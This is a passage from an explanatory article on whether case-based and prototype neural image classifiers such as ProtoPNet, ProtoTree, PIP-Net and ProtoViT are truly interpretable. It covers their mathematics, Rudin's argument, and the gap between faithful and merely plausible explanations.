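# Do Case-Based and Analogical Reasoning Make Neural Classifiers Interpretable?

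## What is the argument that judging by comparison with known cases is interpretable?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, a paragraph or a patient's record, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, which perform a long series of calculations using numbers, often millions of them, learned from labelled examples. They can be very accurate, but nobody can tell from these numbers why a given photograph got its label. Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem with networks that decide by comparison. Such a network stores labelled examples, measures how similar a new input is to each of them, and computes its answer from the similarities. The researchers argue that people can understand these decisions because people often decide in the same way.

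Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, walk through one such decision. They had trained their network, ProtoPNet, on CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a set of photographs of 200 bird species. Given a new photograph, the network compared patches of it with patches of training photographs. The best match for the head of a stored clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954, and the best match for the head of a Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447. The network weighted and added up many such scores for each species, and clay-colored sparrow had the highest total. Someone who asks why can look at the matching patches side by side and see that the bird's head and wing bars resemble those in the training photographs.

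The stored patches are *cases*, which are labelled examples, or parts of them, that a classifier compares with new inputs. An *encoder*, the neural network at the front of the system, first turns each image or patch into a vector, a list of numbers, and the classifier compares these vectors rather than the pixels. The space of all these vectors is the *latent space*, and two patches count as similar when their vectors are close together in it. The simplest classifier of this kind uses *nearest neighbours*. It finds the few stored cases closest to the new input and outputs their most common label. A *prototype* is a vector, learned in training, that stands for a typical case or a typical part of one, so the classifier doesn't have to store every case. Designers often tie a prototype to a real training image so that people can look at it.

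*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, prefers prototypes to a search through all stored examples because the search is slow and the closest example may be a poor representative of its class. The survey also explains why one might compare parts. A recipe for cheesecake with strawberry topping resembles a strawberry pancake recipe in its sauce and a plain cheesecake recipe in everything else, so it makes little sense to compare the entire recipe with either one.

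The same survey contains a small piece of mathematics that matters a good deal later. Write φ for the encoder. Measuring ordinary distance between encoded inputs amounts to defining a new distance between the inputs themselves:

$$d(x_1, x_2) = \lVert \varphi(x_1) - \varphi(x_2) \rVert_2$$

What counts as alike therefore depends on φ. Training shapes φ so that closeness helps to predict the label, and nothing in the formula requires d to match what a person would call a resemblance.

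### Reasoning from cases

The idea is older than these networks. Case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence that took shape in the 1980s, is based on the claim that one can solve a new problem by remembering a similar old one. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, trace it to Roger Schank's work on the role of reminding in human thought, and further back to Wittgenstein's observation that natural concepts such as bird or chair have no useful definition in terms of necessary and sufficient features. A case-based system can store examples of such a concept without defining it.

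Aamodt and Plaza describe case-based reasoning as a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. Their first illustration is a physician whose new patient reminds him of someone he treated two weeks ago. He retrieves that case and reuses its diagnosis and treatment. In the full cycle, he would then revise the proposal if it failed and retain the new case for future use. Aamodt and Plaza add that the physician must be reminded by important symptoms, not by the colour of the patient's hair.

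Neural classifiers usually stop after the first two steps, retrieving similar cases and reusing their labels. Aamodt and Plaza treated plain classification as a reduced form of the method, in which the class of the most similar past case becomes the answer without modification. They would not call a list of feature values with a class label a typical case, since they expected cases to have a richer internal structure.

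A more important difference concerns the hair-colour condition. Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, describes classification as "interpretive" case-based reasoning and gives the example of a tax lawyer who wants a home-office deduction for a client. The lawyer cites earlier cases in which the deduction succeeded, and also has to show that those cases are more relevant than the ones in which it failed. The lawyer must first work out which features of the new situation matter, a step Leake calls situation assessment. Some older programs could account for that step because they held explicit general knowledge about their subject, which they could use to explain why two cases matched and how strongly. In a neural classifier, the encoder does the equivalent work, but the result is a distance, with no counterpart to the lawyer's argument about relevance.

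### Rudin's case for models that are interpretable by design

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who helped design ProtoPNet, made the best-known argument for building such classifiers. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) begins with what she calls black boxes, models that are either too complicated for any human to understand or secret because a company owns them. The usual remedy is to keep the black box, fit a second, simpler model that imitates it, and offer the simpler model as the explanation.

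Rudin objects that if an explanation model imitated the original model perfectly, the original would be unnecessary, so anyone who still needs the original has an imitation that is wrong somewhere. Even if the explanation model is right for 90% of decisions, the user does not know which 10% it gets wrong. Saliency maps, a different kind of explanation, are heat maps that mark the pixels with the most influence on an output, but they do not show what the network does with those pixels. Rudin prints two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

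Rudin would rather constrain the model from the start so that people can follow it. She and her colleagues write this as an optimisation problem: training minimises the average error plus a penalty for being hard to interpret, and a constant sets the trade-off between the two. The penalty should measure different things for different kinds of data. For a table of ages and prior arrests, a short list of rules will do. A rule that used only a few pixels of a photograph would be absurd, so for images Rudin looks at how experts explain hard visual judgements, which is by pointing to parts of the image and saying why they matter. A network that classifies by comparing parts with prototypes can explain its decisions in the same way, and Rudin says its explanations "are the actual computations of the model".

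Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, compare case-based reasoning to the way estate agents price a house by looking at comparable houses that sold recently, and to the way doctors may think about a new patient in terms of similar past ones. *Bayesian Patchworks* (2018), which presents a method that assembles each prediction from several neighbouring cases, makes the same two comparisons and adds that doctors already reason using cases. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) recommends prototypes on the grounds that clinicians often recall typical cases, and gives the example of a model that predicts intermediate risk for a patient who resembles both one patient with short survival and another with moderate survival.

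Rudin rejects the common belief that a model has to give up accuracy to become interpretable. Her best evidence comes from tables of meaningful variables. A three-rule model that used only age and number of past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system that is widely used in American courts and takes in more than 130 factors. In a project on electrical grid failures in New York, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, but the ability to interpret the results and reprocess the data improved it significantly. Rudin also argues that a finite set of data usually permits many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and that if this collection is large and varied enough, it probably contains an interpretable one.

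The evidence for photographs is thinner and comes mainly from the prototype networks themselves, which were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. That is enough to answer the worry about lost accuracy, but accuracy figures can't show whether a network that compares bird parts is interpretable. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had warned of the opposite mistake, in which designers win doctors' trust with transparent models that predict less well, and patients get worse care as a result.

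### The four premises

The argument comes apart into four premises:

1. People understand judgement by comparison with cases.
2. The model really computes its output from the cases on display.
3. Whatever makes the input and the cases alike for the model is something a person can see.
4. A person who sees the cases therefore knows why the model gave its answer, and when to doubt it.

There is good evidence that people reason from cases. Leake lists studies that found people relying on remembered examples when they learned to program or use a text editor, made diagnoses as car mechanics or physicians, or made decisions under time pressure. But the people in those studies used their own memories and their own sense of what was relevant, so the studies don't show whether people would understand a machine's comparisons. Keane and Kenny (2019), who are sympathetic to case-based explanation, concede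 in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* that researchers have not always tested its "natural" transparency extensively on users.

Chen and colleagues say that their network reasons much as ornithologists and physicians would *explain* a classification to other people. Lipton points out that people may decide by one process and explain by another. A birdwatcher may recognise a sparrow instantly and only afterwards find the wing bars to point at. If so, the network's resemblance to experts has some value because it makes the network's display familiar, but the network resembles the way experts explain their judgements and perhaps not the way they reach them.

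The claim that the output comes from the cases is stronger for networks like ProtoPNet, because their similarity scores feed directly into the sum that determines the label. In the arrangement that Keane and Kenny survey, one system predicts and another finds the cases. For example, a neural network estimates the price of a house, and a separate program uses importance weights extracted from the network to look up similar houses with similar prices. Both designs could show the user a prediction beside some comparable examples, but only in networks like ProtoPNet is the comparison with cases used to compute the prediction. Even there, the network makes the comparison after the encoder has turned the pixels into vectors, and much of the decision may lie in how the encoder does so.

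The argument therefore depends on whether people can see the likeness. Chen and colleagues reason that if a patch of the input lies very close to a prototype in the latent space, then the input contains a concept similar to the one the prototype represents. The arithmetic guarantees the closeness, but the similarity of the concepts is an inference. Rudin and colleagues accept that a person may not understand the whole route from image to features, but reply that the person may still be able to check by eye that the network has picked out a particular feature. To do this, the person looks at two patches and judges what they have in common. Two sparrow heads share the shape of the bill and the stripe on the crown, but also brightness, angle, sharpness of focus and background. Rudin writes cautiously in the caption of her sparrow example that the top prototype "seems to be comparing" the heads.

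If this works, a person can judge the model case by case. Rudin and Carlson say that physicians who know which cases the network uses, and how it compares them, can decide for themselves whether to trust a prediction. Displaying the cases shows physicians which ones the network uses, but shows how it compares them only if the likeness is visible. In Rudin and colleagues' view, an interpretable model lets users decide whether to trust it, and they may well decide not to.

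The mammogram example shows the argument at its strongest. Some training images contain stray text, perhaps a doctor's note or a patient's number, and a network can learn a patch of this text as a prototype for cancer. A radiologist who sees that patch knows at once that something is wrong, because the fault is visible in the prototype itself. The radiologist would not see the fault if the network displayed a plausible patch of tissue but matched it on the exposure of the film.

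### Explanations that inform and explanations that convince

The argument is easy to misjudge if different purposes of explanation are confused. Keane and Kenny adopt a distinction from earlier work in case-based reasoning between *transparency*, which concerns how a system reached its answer, and *justification*, which concerns why the answer is a good one. A page of a field guide justifies the label "clay-colored sparrow" very well, even if the network chose that label because of the twig the bird was sitting on. An exact trace of the computation would be transparent, but it might lead back to a mislabelled training photograph, which would not justify the answer. Cases can serve either purpose, and a reader who finds them persuasive may be responding to how well they justify the answer while believing that they show how the network reached it.

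Lipton draws a related distinction between transparency and post-hoc explanation, which is produced for a decision that was computed without it. He classes displays of similar cases as post-hoc when the cases come from a search through an ordinary network's latent space. For example, a tumour might be said to have been labelled "malignant" because the network represents it much as it represents certain other tumours. He thinks such a display may be useful without revealing how the model works.

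He also distinguishes three standards of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can step through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The third standard is that people understand the training procedure well enough to know, for instance, that it will settle on a unique solution. A case-based neural classifier is not simulatable, since no one can work through the encoder by hand. The final sum of similarities is simple enough to follow, though it is long when there are ten prototypes for each of 200 species. Whether the prototypes have intuitive meanings is the same question as whether the likeness is visible. Rudin and colleagues allow for such mixed results by distinguishing fully interpretable models from partially interpretable ones, and they often prefer the former.

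In experiments, *simulatability* usually refers instead to how well a person can predict the model's output from its explanation. An experimenter might show people the matched sparrow patches, hide the label, and ask what the network will output. This sense is more useful for neural networks because it can be measured even when nobody can follow the calculation. The test needs to include photographs that the network misclassifies. Otherwise, anyone who knows birds can score well by naming the bird and ignoring the explanation.

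The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility matters most. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what determined the model's output. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions in a game and another, trained on human players' explanations, describes the strategy in words. Those words may sound right without describing how the system chose. He warns that tuning explanations to please people may, deliberately or not, produce misleading ones. He adds that people also give misleading explanations, as when admissions officers attributed decisions to virtues such as "leadership" that often disguised discrimination.

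Rudin gives an example of an explanation that is false even though its predictions roughly match the original model's. The original model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and never uses race. Both factors correlate with race in the data, so an explanation model could reproduce the predictions fairly well by predicting rearrest whenever the person is black. She argues that the news organisation ProPublica made this sort of error about COMPAS when it fitted a simple model to the scores and concluded that they depended on race.

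Real cases can mislead in the same way, even when the display accurately shows which case the network used. Suppose that a network has learned to recognise gulls from photographs in which nearly every gull stands in front of the sea. Given a new picture of a gull on a beach, it finds a stored gull close by in the latent space and outputs "gull". The two vectors are close because both pictures have a grey-blue band across the middle. A person comparing the photographs notices that both birds have yellow bills and white heads, and concludes that the network matched the birds. The label is correct and the network did use the stored photograph, but the viewer's explanation of the match is plausible and wrong. Nothing in the display warns the viewer that the network could also label a crow on the same beach a gull.

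## How does a neural network classify by comparing an input with cases?

Every neural case-based classifier starts with an encoder, which turns images into vectors. The encoder determines whether the network matches two photographs on the gull or on the sea behind it. Designs differ in how they use the vectors. A classifier can keep every training example or learn a few prototypes, and it can compare whole images or patches. It can turn similarities into a label with a vote, a weighted sum or a path through a tree. These choices determine which cases a person can look at afterwards and how much of the decision those cases account for.

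### A vote among neighbours

In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) took ordinary trained networks and changed only how the networks arrive at a label. Each layer of a neural network turns the previous layer's output into a new vector. In an image classifier, the early layers typically respond to simple shapes and colours and the later ones to parts of objects. Papernot and McDaniel ran every training image through the network and recorded its vector at each layer, so each layer had its own latent space of labelled points.

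A new image then goes through four steps:

1. The network processes the image and produces one vector per layer.
2. At each layer, a search finds the *k* training images whose vectors point in the most similar direction. Papernot and McDaniel used *k* = 75.
3. The program collects the labels of all these neighbours.
4. For each possible label *j*, it counts the neighbours that have a different label.

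If Ω<sub>λ</sub> is the collection of neighbours' labels at layer λ, the count for input *x* and label *j* is

$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda} \left| \{ i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j \} \right|$$

A low count means the training data support the label. To judge whether a count is low enough, Papernot and McDaniel held back a set of labelled images (750 in two of their three tests) and computed the same count for each one with its correct label. The score of label *j* is the share of held-back images whose count was at least as high as α(*x*, *j*). The predicted label is the one with the highest score. That score is the prediction's *credibility*, and one minus the second-highest score is its *confidence*.

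Suppose the search returns 225 neighbours for a handwritten digit across the network's three layers, 200 labelled "3" and 25 labelled "8". The number of neighbours with a different label is then 25 for "3" and 200 for "8". If 300 of the 750 held-back images had counts of 25 or more, "3" scores 0.40. If only 15 had counts of 200 or more, "8" scores 0.02. The classifier outputs "3" with a credibility of 0.40, which is the score for "3", and a confidence of 0.98, which is 1 minus the score for "8".

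The vote barely changed accuracy. On handwritten digits it got 99.1% right, against 99.2% for the unmodified network, and on traffic signs 93.6% against 93.4%. Its credibility score was also a better sign that no stored case was relevant. When Papernot and McDaniel fed printed letters to a classifier trained only on digits, credibility averaged 6%, while the unmodified network's probability for its top digit averaged 33%.

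Papernot and McDaniel also tried using the neighbours as explanations. Other researchers had found that a popular network gave the label "basketball" to a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football. The ten nearest training images with that label showed seven black and three white basketball players, with a ball of similar colour in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the label changed to "racket" and the nearest images all showed white tennis players against green backgrounds. They conjectured that the ball had contributed to the first label, but did not rule out skin colour. The neighbours alone could not have shown which features mattered, because they also resembled the photograph in the colour of the clothes and the position of the arms. Cropping gave better evidence that the ball mattered, because it changed the label. Papernot and McDaniel picked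 these neighbours from the class that the network had already predicted, so the neighbours illustrated the label without helping to determine it.

### Whole-image prototypes and a decoder

A vote among neighbours requires the program to keep the whole training set, and a person who wants to see every neighbour that voted has to look at 75 images per layer. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) replaces the stored examples with a few prototypes that the network learns together with its encoder.

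Their main example was handwritten digits. The encoder φ compresses the 784 pixels of an image into a vector **z** of 40 numbers. The network holds 15 prototypes **p**<sub>1</sub>, …, **p**<sub>15</sub>, each also a vector of 40 numbers, and computes the squared distance from **z** to every one. The score of class *k* is a weighted sum of these distances:

$$v_k = \sum_{j=1}^{15} W_{kj} \, \lVert \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{p}_j \rVert_2^2$$

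A standard function called softmax then turns the ten scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all ten.

The important weights are negative because the sum uses distances, not similarities. The prototype that resembles a 0 had a weight of −25.66 for the class "0", so each unit of squared distance from it lowers an image's score for that class by 25.66. The network therefore classifies largely by elimination. It labels an image of a 6 as "6" because the image is far from the prototypes of the other digits, which greatly lowers the scores for those classes.

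People can't recognise a digit from a vector of 40 numbers, so Li and colleagues also trained a decoder, a second network that turns vectors back into images. Training jointly minimises the classification error, the decoder's error in reproducing the training images, and two further terms.

$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_i \lVert \mathbf{p}_j - \varphi(x_i) \rVert_2^2 \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_j \lVert \varphi(x_i) - \mathbf{p}_j \rVert_2^2$$

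Here *m* is the number of prototypes and *n* is the number of training images. *R*<sub>1</sub> pulls every prototype towards some training image, and *R*<sub>2</sub> pulls every training image towards some prototype. Li and colleagues tested the effect of each term by removing it from a network that judged the angle of rendered cars. Without *R*<sub>1</sub>, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images. Without *R*<sub>2</sub>, some prototypes were very similar, and the set did not cover the full range of angles.

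The digit network was 99.22% accurate, against 99.23% for a conventional network of similar complexity, and most of its decoded prototypes were sharp, recognisable digits. However, one prototype that looked like a 2 counted less towards the class "2" (weight −2.69) than towards "7" (−4.82) or "8" (−4.14). Li and colleagues point out that the shape would be a 7 without its tail and an 8 if two of its ends met. Someone who saw the picture without the weights would have misunderstood what this prototype did. Li and colleagues say only that their design makes it possible to "partially trace the path of classification".

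The decoder is a weak point because the picture shown is its rendering of a prototype, not a training image. It worked for small, simple images, but Chen and colleagues report that it fails to produce realistic prototypes for natural photographs. They designed ProtoPNet without a decoder and had it compare parts of images instead of whole ones.

### How ProtoPNet scores an image

ProtoPNet's encoder consists of the convolutional layers of a standard image network plus two small layers. Convolutional layers slide small filters across an image, so their output roughly preserves where each feature was in the image. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the output is a grid of 7 by 7 vectors, each with 128, 256 or 512 numbers depending on the version. Each vector represents one patch of the photograph. A prototype is a vector of the same length, so the network can compare it with any patch.

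Each class has ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 for the 200 species in CUB. For each prototype, the network computes the squared distance *d*² to all 49 patch vectors and converts each distance into a similarity:

$$s = \log\left(\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}\right)$$

The constant ε is a small positive number that keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero. The similarity is highest there and falls towards zero as the distance grows. The logarithm makes the similarity change steeply at small distances, where halving the squared distance adds roughly 0.7 to it.

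The network then keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, a step called max pooling. A prototype of a head can therefore match a head anywhere in the picture, and a second good match adds nothing to the score. The 98,000 comparisons produce 2,000 similarity scores, one per prototype. Each class's score is a weighted sum of these similarity scores, and softmax turns the class scores into probabilities. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched a prototype of that species with a similarity of 6.499 and the wing matched another with 4.392, and both contributed to that species' score.

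A small example with two classes, the clay-colored sparrow and Brewer's sparrow, and one prototype for each shows the whole calculation. Suppose ε is 0.0001, the patch closest to the clay-colored prototype is at a squared distance of 0.02, and the patch closest to the Brewer's prototype is at 0.30. These distances are invented, but they give similarities close to the published ones for the sparrow photograph. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for the other.

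| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity | Adds to clay-colored score | Adds to Brewer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-colored sparrow | 0.02 | log(1.02 / 0.0201) = 3.927 | 3.927 | −1.963 |
| Brewer's sparrow | 0.30 | log(1.30 / 0.3001) = 1.466 | −0.733 | 1.466 |
| **Total** | | | **3.194** | **−0.497** |

The scores are about 3.19 and −0.50, and softmax gives the clay-colored sparrow a probability of

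$$\frac{e^{3.194}}{e^{3.194} + e^{-0.497}} \approx 0.98$$

### How ProtoPNet learns its prototypes

Chen and colleagues assign each prototype to a class before training. In the first of three training stages, they adjust the encoder and the prototypes together, keeping each prototype's weight fixed at 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. Li and colleagues had learned these weights during training, and one prototype that looked like a 2 ended up counting more toward 7 and 8 than toward 2.

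This stage minimises the classification error plus two further terms, the cluster loss and the separation loss, each multiplied by a constant that sets its importance:

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\mathbf{p}_j \in \mathbf{P}_{y_i}} \; \min_{\mathbf{z}} \lVert \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{p}_j \rVert_2^2 \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\mathbf{p}_j \notin \mathbf{P}_{y_i}} \; \min_{\mathbf{z}} \lVert \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{p}_j \rVert_2^2$$

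In both, **z** runs over the patch vectors of training image *i*, and **P**<sub>*y<sub>i</sub>*</sub> is the set of prototypes for that image's correct class. The cluster loss is small when each image has at least one patch close to a prototype of its own class. The separation loss has a minus sign, so it decreases as the patches move away from the prototypes of other classes. Blurred foliage that appears behind many species would match prototypes of the wrong classes, so the separation loss discourages the network from using it. Foliage that appears behind only one species makes both losses as small as a wing bar does. The network is trained on species labels alone, with no information about where the heads and wings are and no instruction to prefer them.

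The second stage is *projection*. After the first stage, a prototype is a vector that may not correspond to any actual photograph. The program therefore searches all the training images of the prototype's class for the patch vector closest to the prototype, and replaces the prototype with that vector. The prototype is then exactly the encoder's output for a patch of a real photograph, so the network can display that patch as its case.

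Moving the prototypes could change the network's answers. Chen and colleagues prove that it will not do so for a correctly classified image if the prototypes move only a short way, relative to their distances from the image's patches, and if the top two classes are far enough apart. The theorem assumes that prototypes have no weight for other classes, and the gap it requires is

$$2m' \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

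where *m*′ is the number of prototypes per class and δ, a number between 0 and 1, reflects how far the prototypes may move. With ten prototypes per class, the gap comes to at least 13.9 points whatever the value of δ. Many predictions with a smaller gap may survive projection too, but the theorem does not cover them. In practice, the network relies on the cluster loss to keep prototypes close to real patches from the start.

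In the third stage, the encoder and prototypes stay fixed and the program adjusts only the weights in the final sum. It penalises the weights between each prototype and the classes it doesn't belong to, shrinking them from −0.5 towards zero. Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely less on reasoning of the form "it is this species because it is not that one". Suppose the cases and distances in the sparrow example stayed the same, but both negative weights fell to zero and the others stayed at 1. The scores would be 3.93 and 1.47, and the probability of a clay-colored sparrow would drop from 0.98 to 0.92.

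A separate procedure draws the rectangle that a viewer sees around a matching patch. It smoothly enlarges the 7 by 7 map of similarities for one prototype to the size of the photograph, then draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of the values. The network uses the patch vector, not this rectangle, to compute a label. The rectangle is an estimate of which pixels the vector represents.

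### ProtoTree: from a sum to a path

A full ProtoPNet explanation for one bird lists 2,000 prototypes with their scores. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) keeps the encoder and the patch comparison but replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree, called ProtoTree. Each branching point holds one prototype. The network finds the image patch nearest to that prototype and sends the image to the right with probability exp(−*d*), where *d* is the distance between them, and otherwise to the left. The probability of going right is 0.90 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.14 at a distance of 2.

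Each leaf, or end point, of the tree holds a set of class probabilities. The probability that an image reaches a leaf is the product of the probabilities along the path to it, and the prediction is the average of all the leaves' class probabilities, weighted by these products. Sending the image down every branch with some probability makes the tree trainable, but it also gives every prototype some influence on every prediction. When Nauta and colleagues followed only the path to the most probable leaf after training, the label matched that of the full calculation for 99.9% of the CUB test images.

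The resulting explanation is much shorter. A pruned tree for CUB had about 200 prototypes, and a typical bird's path through the tree included about eight of them. In one example, the tree identified a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and the *absence* of a black stripe near the eye. Absence is harder to check than presence because the viewer has no matching patch to look at and knows only that the nearest patch was not close enough. Nauta and colleagues also needed to project the prototypes onto real patches only once, at the end, because training had already brought them to an average distance of 0.002 from a real patch. According to them, ProtoPNet repeats this step every tenth pass through the training data.

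The shorter path made some odd cases easy to spot. One tree used a green leaf to distinguish gray catbirds from black terns, because the terns in the training photographs usually had sky or water around them.

### PIP-Net: prototypes without stored vectors

ProtoPNet and ProtoTree pull images of the same class towards the same prototypes, whether or not their parts look alike. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the danger with cartoons in which children are happy if a sun or a dog is present. A network could label every cartoon correctly with a single prototype that responds to both, although no person would call suns and dogs similar.

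PIP-Net's encoder produces a finer grid, of 26 by 26 or 28 by 28 patches. Each number in a patch's vector stands for one prototype, and the network neither stores prototype vectors nor computes distances to them. Softmax makes the numbers in each vector add up to 1, so they act as probabilities that the patch belongs to each prototype. For each prototype, the network keeps the highest value across the image as a presence score between 0 and 1. It multiplies the presence scores by weights that can't be negative, most of which are zero, and adds up the results for each class.

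The network first learns its prototypes without class labels. The program makes two altered versions of each training image, with changes a person would consider unimportant, and trains the encoder to assign corresponding patches to the same prototype. For two patch vectors **z**′ and **z**″, the loss is −log(**z**′ · **z**″), which reaches zero only when both put all their probability on the same prototype. A second term requires each prototype to appear somewhere in every batch of images, which prevents the network from assigning every patch to a single prototype. The network then uses the class labels to learn its weights and adjust the prototypes to the task.

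On CUB, one version of PIP-Net used 495 prototypes, and about ten for a single image, of which four counted towards the predicted species. Because the weights are never negative and the final scores need not add up to a fixed total, every score can be near zero, and the network can then decline to answer. A version trained only on cats and dogs, with its thresholds set to accept 95% of pet photographs, wrongly accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs.

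PIP-Net's prototypes are less closely tied to cases because the network has no projection step. The patches shown for a prototype are the training patches that score highest for it, and the network does not compare the new image with any of them. It is a case-based classifier only in the broad sense that training examples illustrate what each prototype responds to. The examples illustrate some prototypes better than others. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds on PIP-Net, reports that users often encounter prototypes that lack conceptual clarity.

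### ProtoViT: flexible parts and a transformer

In *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) take the opposite view of projection. They argue that without projection a prototype is an arbitrary vector, and that showing the training patch nearest to it explains nothing because even that patch may be far away. Their network, ProtoViT, keeps projection and changes the encoder and the shape of the prototypes.

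The encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches, turns each into a vector and then repeatedly updates every vector with information from the others. A ProtoViT prototype consists of up to four smaller vectors, called sub-prototypes. Each matches one patch, so together they can follow the outline of a tail or a wing better than a rectangle can. The network measures the similarity of two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which ranges from −1 to 1. It first matches the most similar sub-prototype and patch, then repeatedly matches the next most similar pair from the remaining sub-prototypes and neighbouring patches until every sub-prototype has a patch. The prototype's overall similarity is the sum of the similarities of these pairs.

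Training can switch off sub-prototypes that don't resemble the rest, and the network then scales up the sum of the remaining cosine similarities to compensate. If three of four sub-prototypes remain, with cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their total of 2.4 becomes 2.4 × 4/3 = 3.2. An extra loss term pushes the sub-prototypes within each prototype to be similar in the latent space, on the theory that they should all represent the same feature, such as a bird's feet.

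Switching from distance to angle has also helped ProtoPNet, the original design. *This Looks Better than That* (2024) found that angular similarity and a systematic search for good training settings were enough to make ProtoPNet the most accurate part-prototype network on CUB with several encoders. *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, by Moffett, Willard and colleagues, found that the same switch makes ProtoPNet much less sensitive to its training settings. The two measures can give very different results. The vectors (1, 1) and (3, 3) point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is perfect, but the squared distance between them is 8. Designers can therefore change what counts as similar for accuracy or convenience, and the matching patches will look much the same to a viewer.

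### Which steps a person can check

Ma and colleagues describe networks like ProtoPNet as models in which "all calculations can be visibly checked". This holds for the calculations after the encoder. Anyone with the similarity scores and the weights can repeat the final sum and confirm that it gives the label. If training has reduced the weights between classes to zero, the sum for one species has only ten terms. Checking a ProtoTree in the same way means following a path of at most nine branches.

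With some methods, a person can also check which training images the cases come from. In Papernot and McDaniel's method, the neighbours are labelled training images that anyone can look up. In ProtoPNet, someone with access to the model can run the source photograph through the encoder again. If the projection worked, one of the photograph's 49 patch vectors will equal the prototype exactly, and the similarity will take its maximum value, log(1/ε), which is 9.21 in the sparrow example. This test isn't possible for PIP-Net, which has no stored vector to compare, or for Li and colleagues' method, whose decoded pictures were never photographs.

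The encoder is hard to check in this way. A squared distance of 0.02 between a patch and a prototype is the sum of at least 128 squared differences, one for each number in the vectors. A program can print them all, but none is labelled "shape of the bill" or "brightness". *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) describes both PIP-Net and ProtoViT as an encoder followed by a prototype layer and a linear layer, and attributes the weakness of both to their reliance on "opaque latent representations". The distances also need not match human judgement. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) showed that ordinary image compression can sharply lower the similarity a model computes between patches that look alike to people.

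It is also uncertain how much of the photograph a patch vector describes. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer blends information from all patches and that the deeper layers of convolutional networks can also draw on the entire image.

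## Do similar cases explain a network that did not use them?

ProtoPNet and its relatives have comparison with cases built into them before training. Ordinary networks make no such comparison. Their last layer multiplies the numbers in a vector by learned weights and adds up the results for each class. Once training ends, the training examples play no part in this calculation. Many researchers still explain these networks with cases. They search the trained network's latent space for the training examples closest to the new input and show them to the user, a practice known as *post-hoc explanation by example*.

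### From hidden layers to twin systems

Rich Caruana and colleagues proposed the idea in 1999 for a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. According to Keane and Kenny, Caruana's team took the numbers that a patient's record produced in the network's hidden layer, between input and output, and searched for earlier patients with similar numbers. A doctor could then see a high-risk prediction beside the record of a patient whom the network represented similarly. The team gave no detailed results and reported no user trials.

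At about the same time, a group at the Korean institute KAIST began to pair networks with case-based programs. Keane and Kenny call such a pair a *twin system*. The network makes the prediction, and the case-based program finds the neighbours using weights extracted from the network. One KAIST method weighted each feature by setting it to zero in every training example and averaging the change in the network's predictions. Suppose a network's house-price estimates change by £40,000 on average without the location and by £5,000 without the floor area. Matching the location would then count eight times as much in the search as matching the floor area.

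A single set of weights is crude if floor area matters more in some districts than in others. In the mid-2000s, Conor Nugent and Pádraig Cunningham in Dublin computed new weights for each input by making many slightly altered copies of it, having the network label them, and fitting a simple linear model to the results.

Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, recommend choosing cases for their usefulness as explanations rather than always showing the nearest one. Their group, which worked with data on blood alcohol, sometimes picked a case closer to the *decision boundary*, where the predicted label changes. For example, a driver whom the model puts over the limit may be more convinced by the case of someone who drank less and was also over the limit. Such a case is a good argument for the verdict, but the program chose it because it is persuasive,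 and the network may have reached the verdict in some other way.

### Influence functions

A close neighbour need not have mattered to the network at all. If the training set contains a thousand nearly identical photographs of gulls, deleting the closest one will probably change nothing. *Influence functions* estimate how much each training example changed the model. Akbarnejad, Bigras and Ray (2021), in *GPEX, A Framework For Interpreting Artificial Neural Networks*, explain why an estimate is necessary: deleting each example in turn and retraining the network would take far too long. The method instead calculates how the learned parameters would shift if one example counted slightly less in training. For the deletion of an example *z* from a training set of *n*, the estimated shift is

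$$\Delta\hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{n}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

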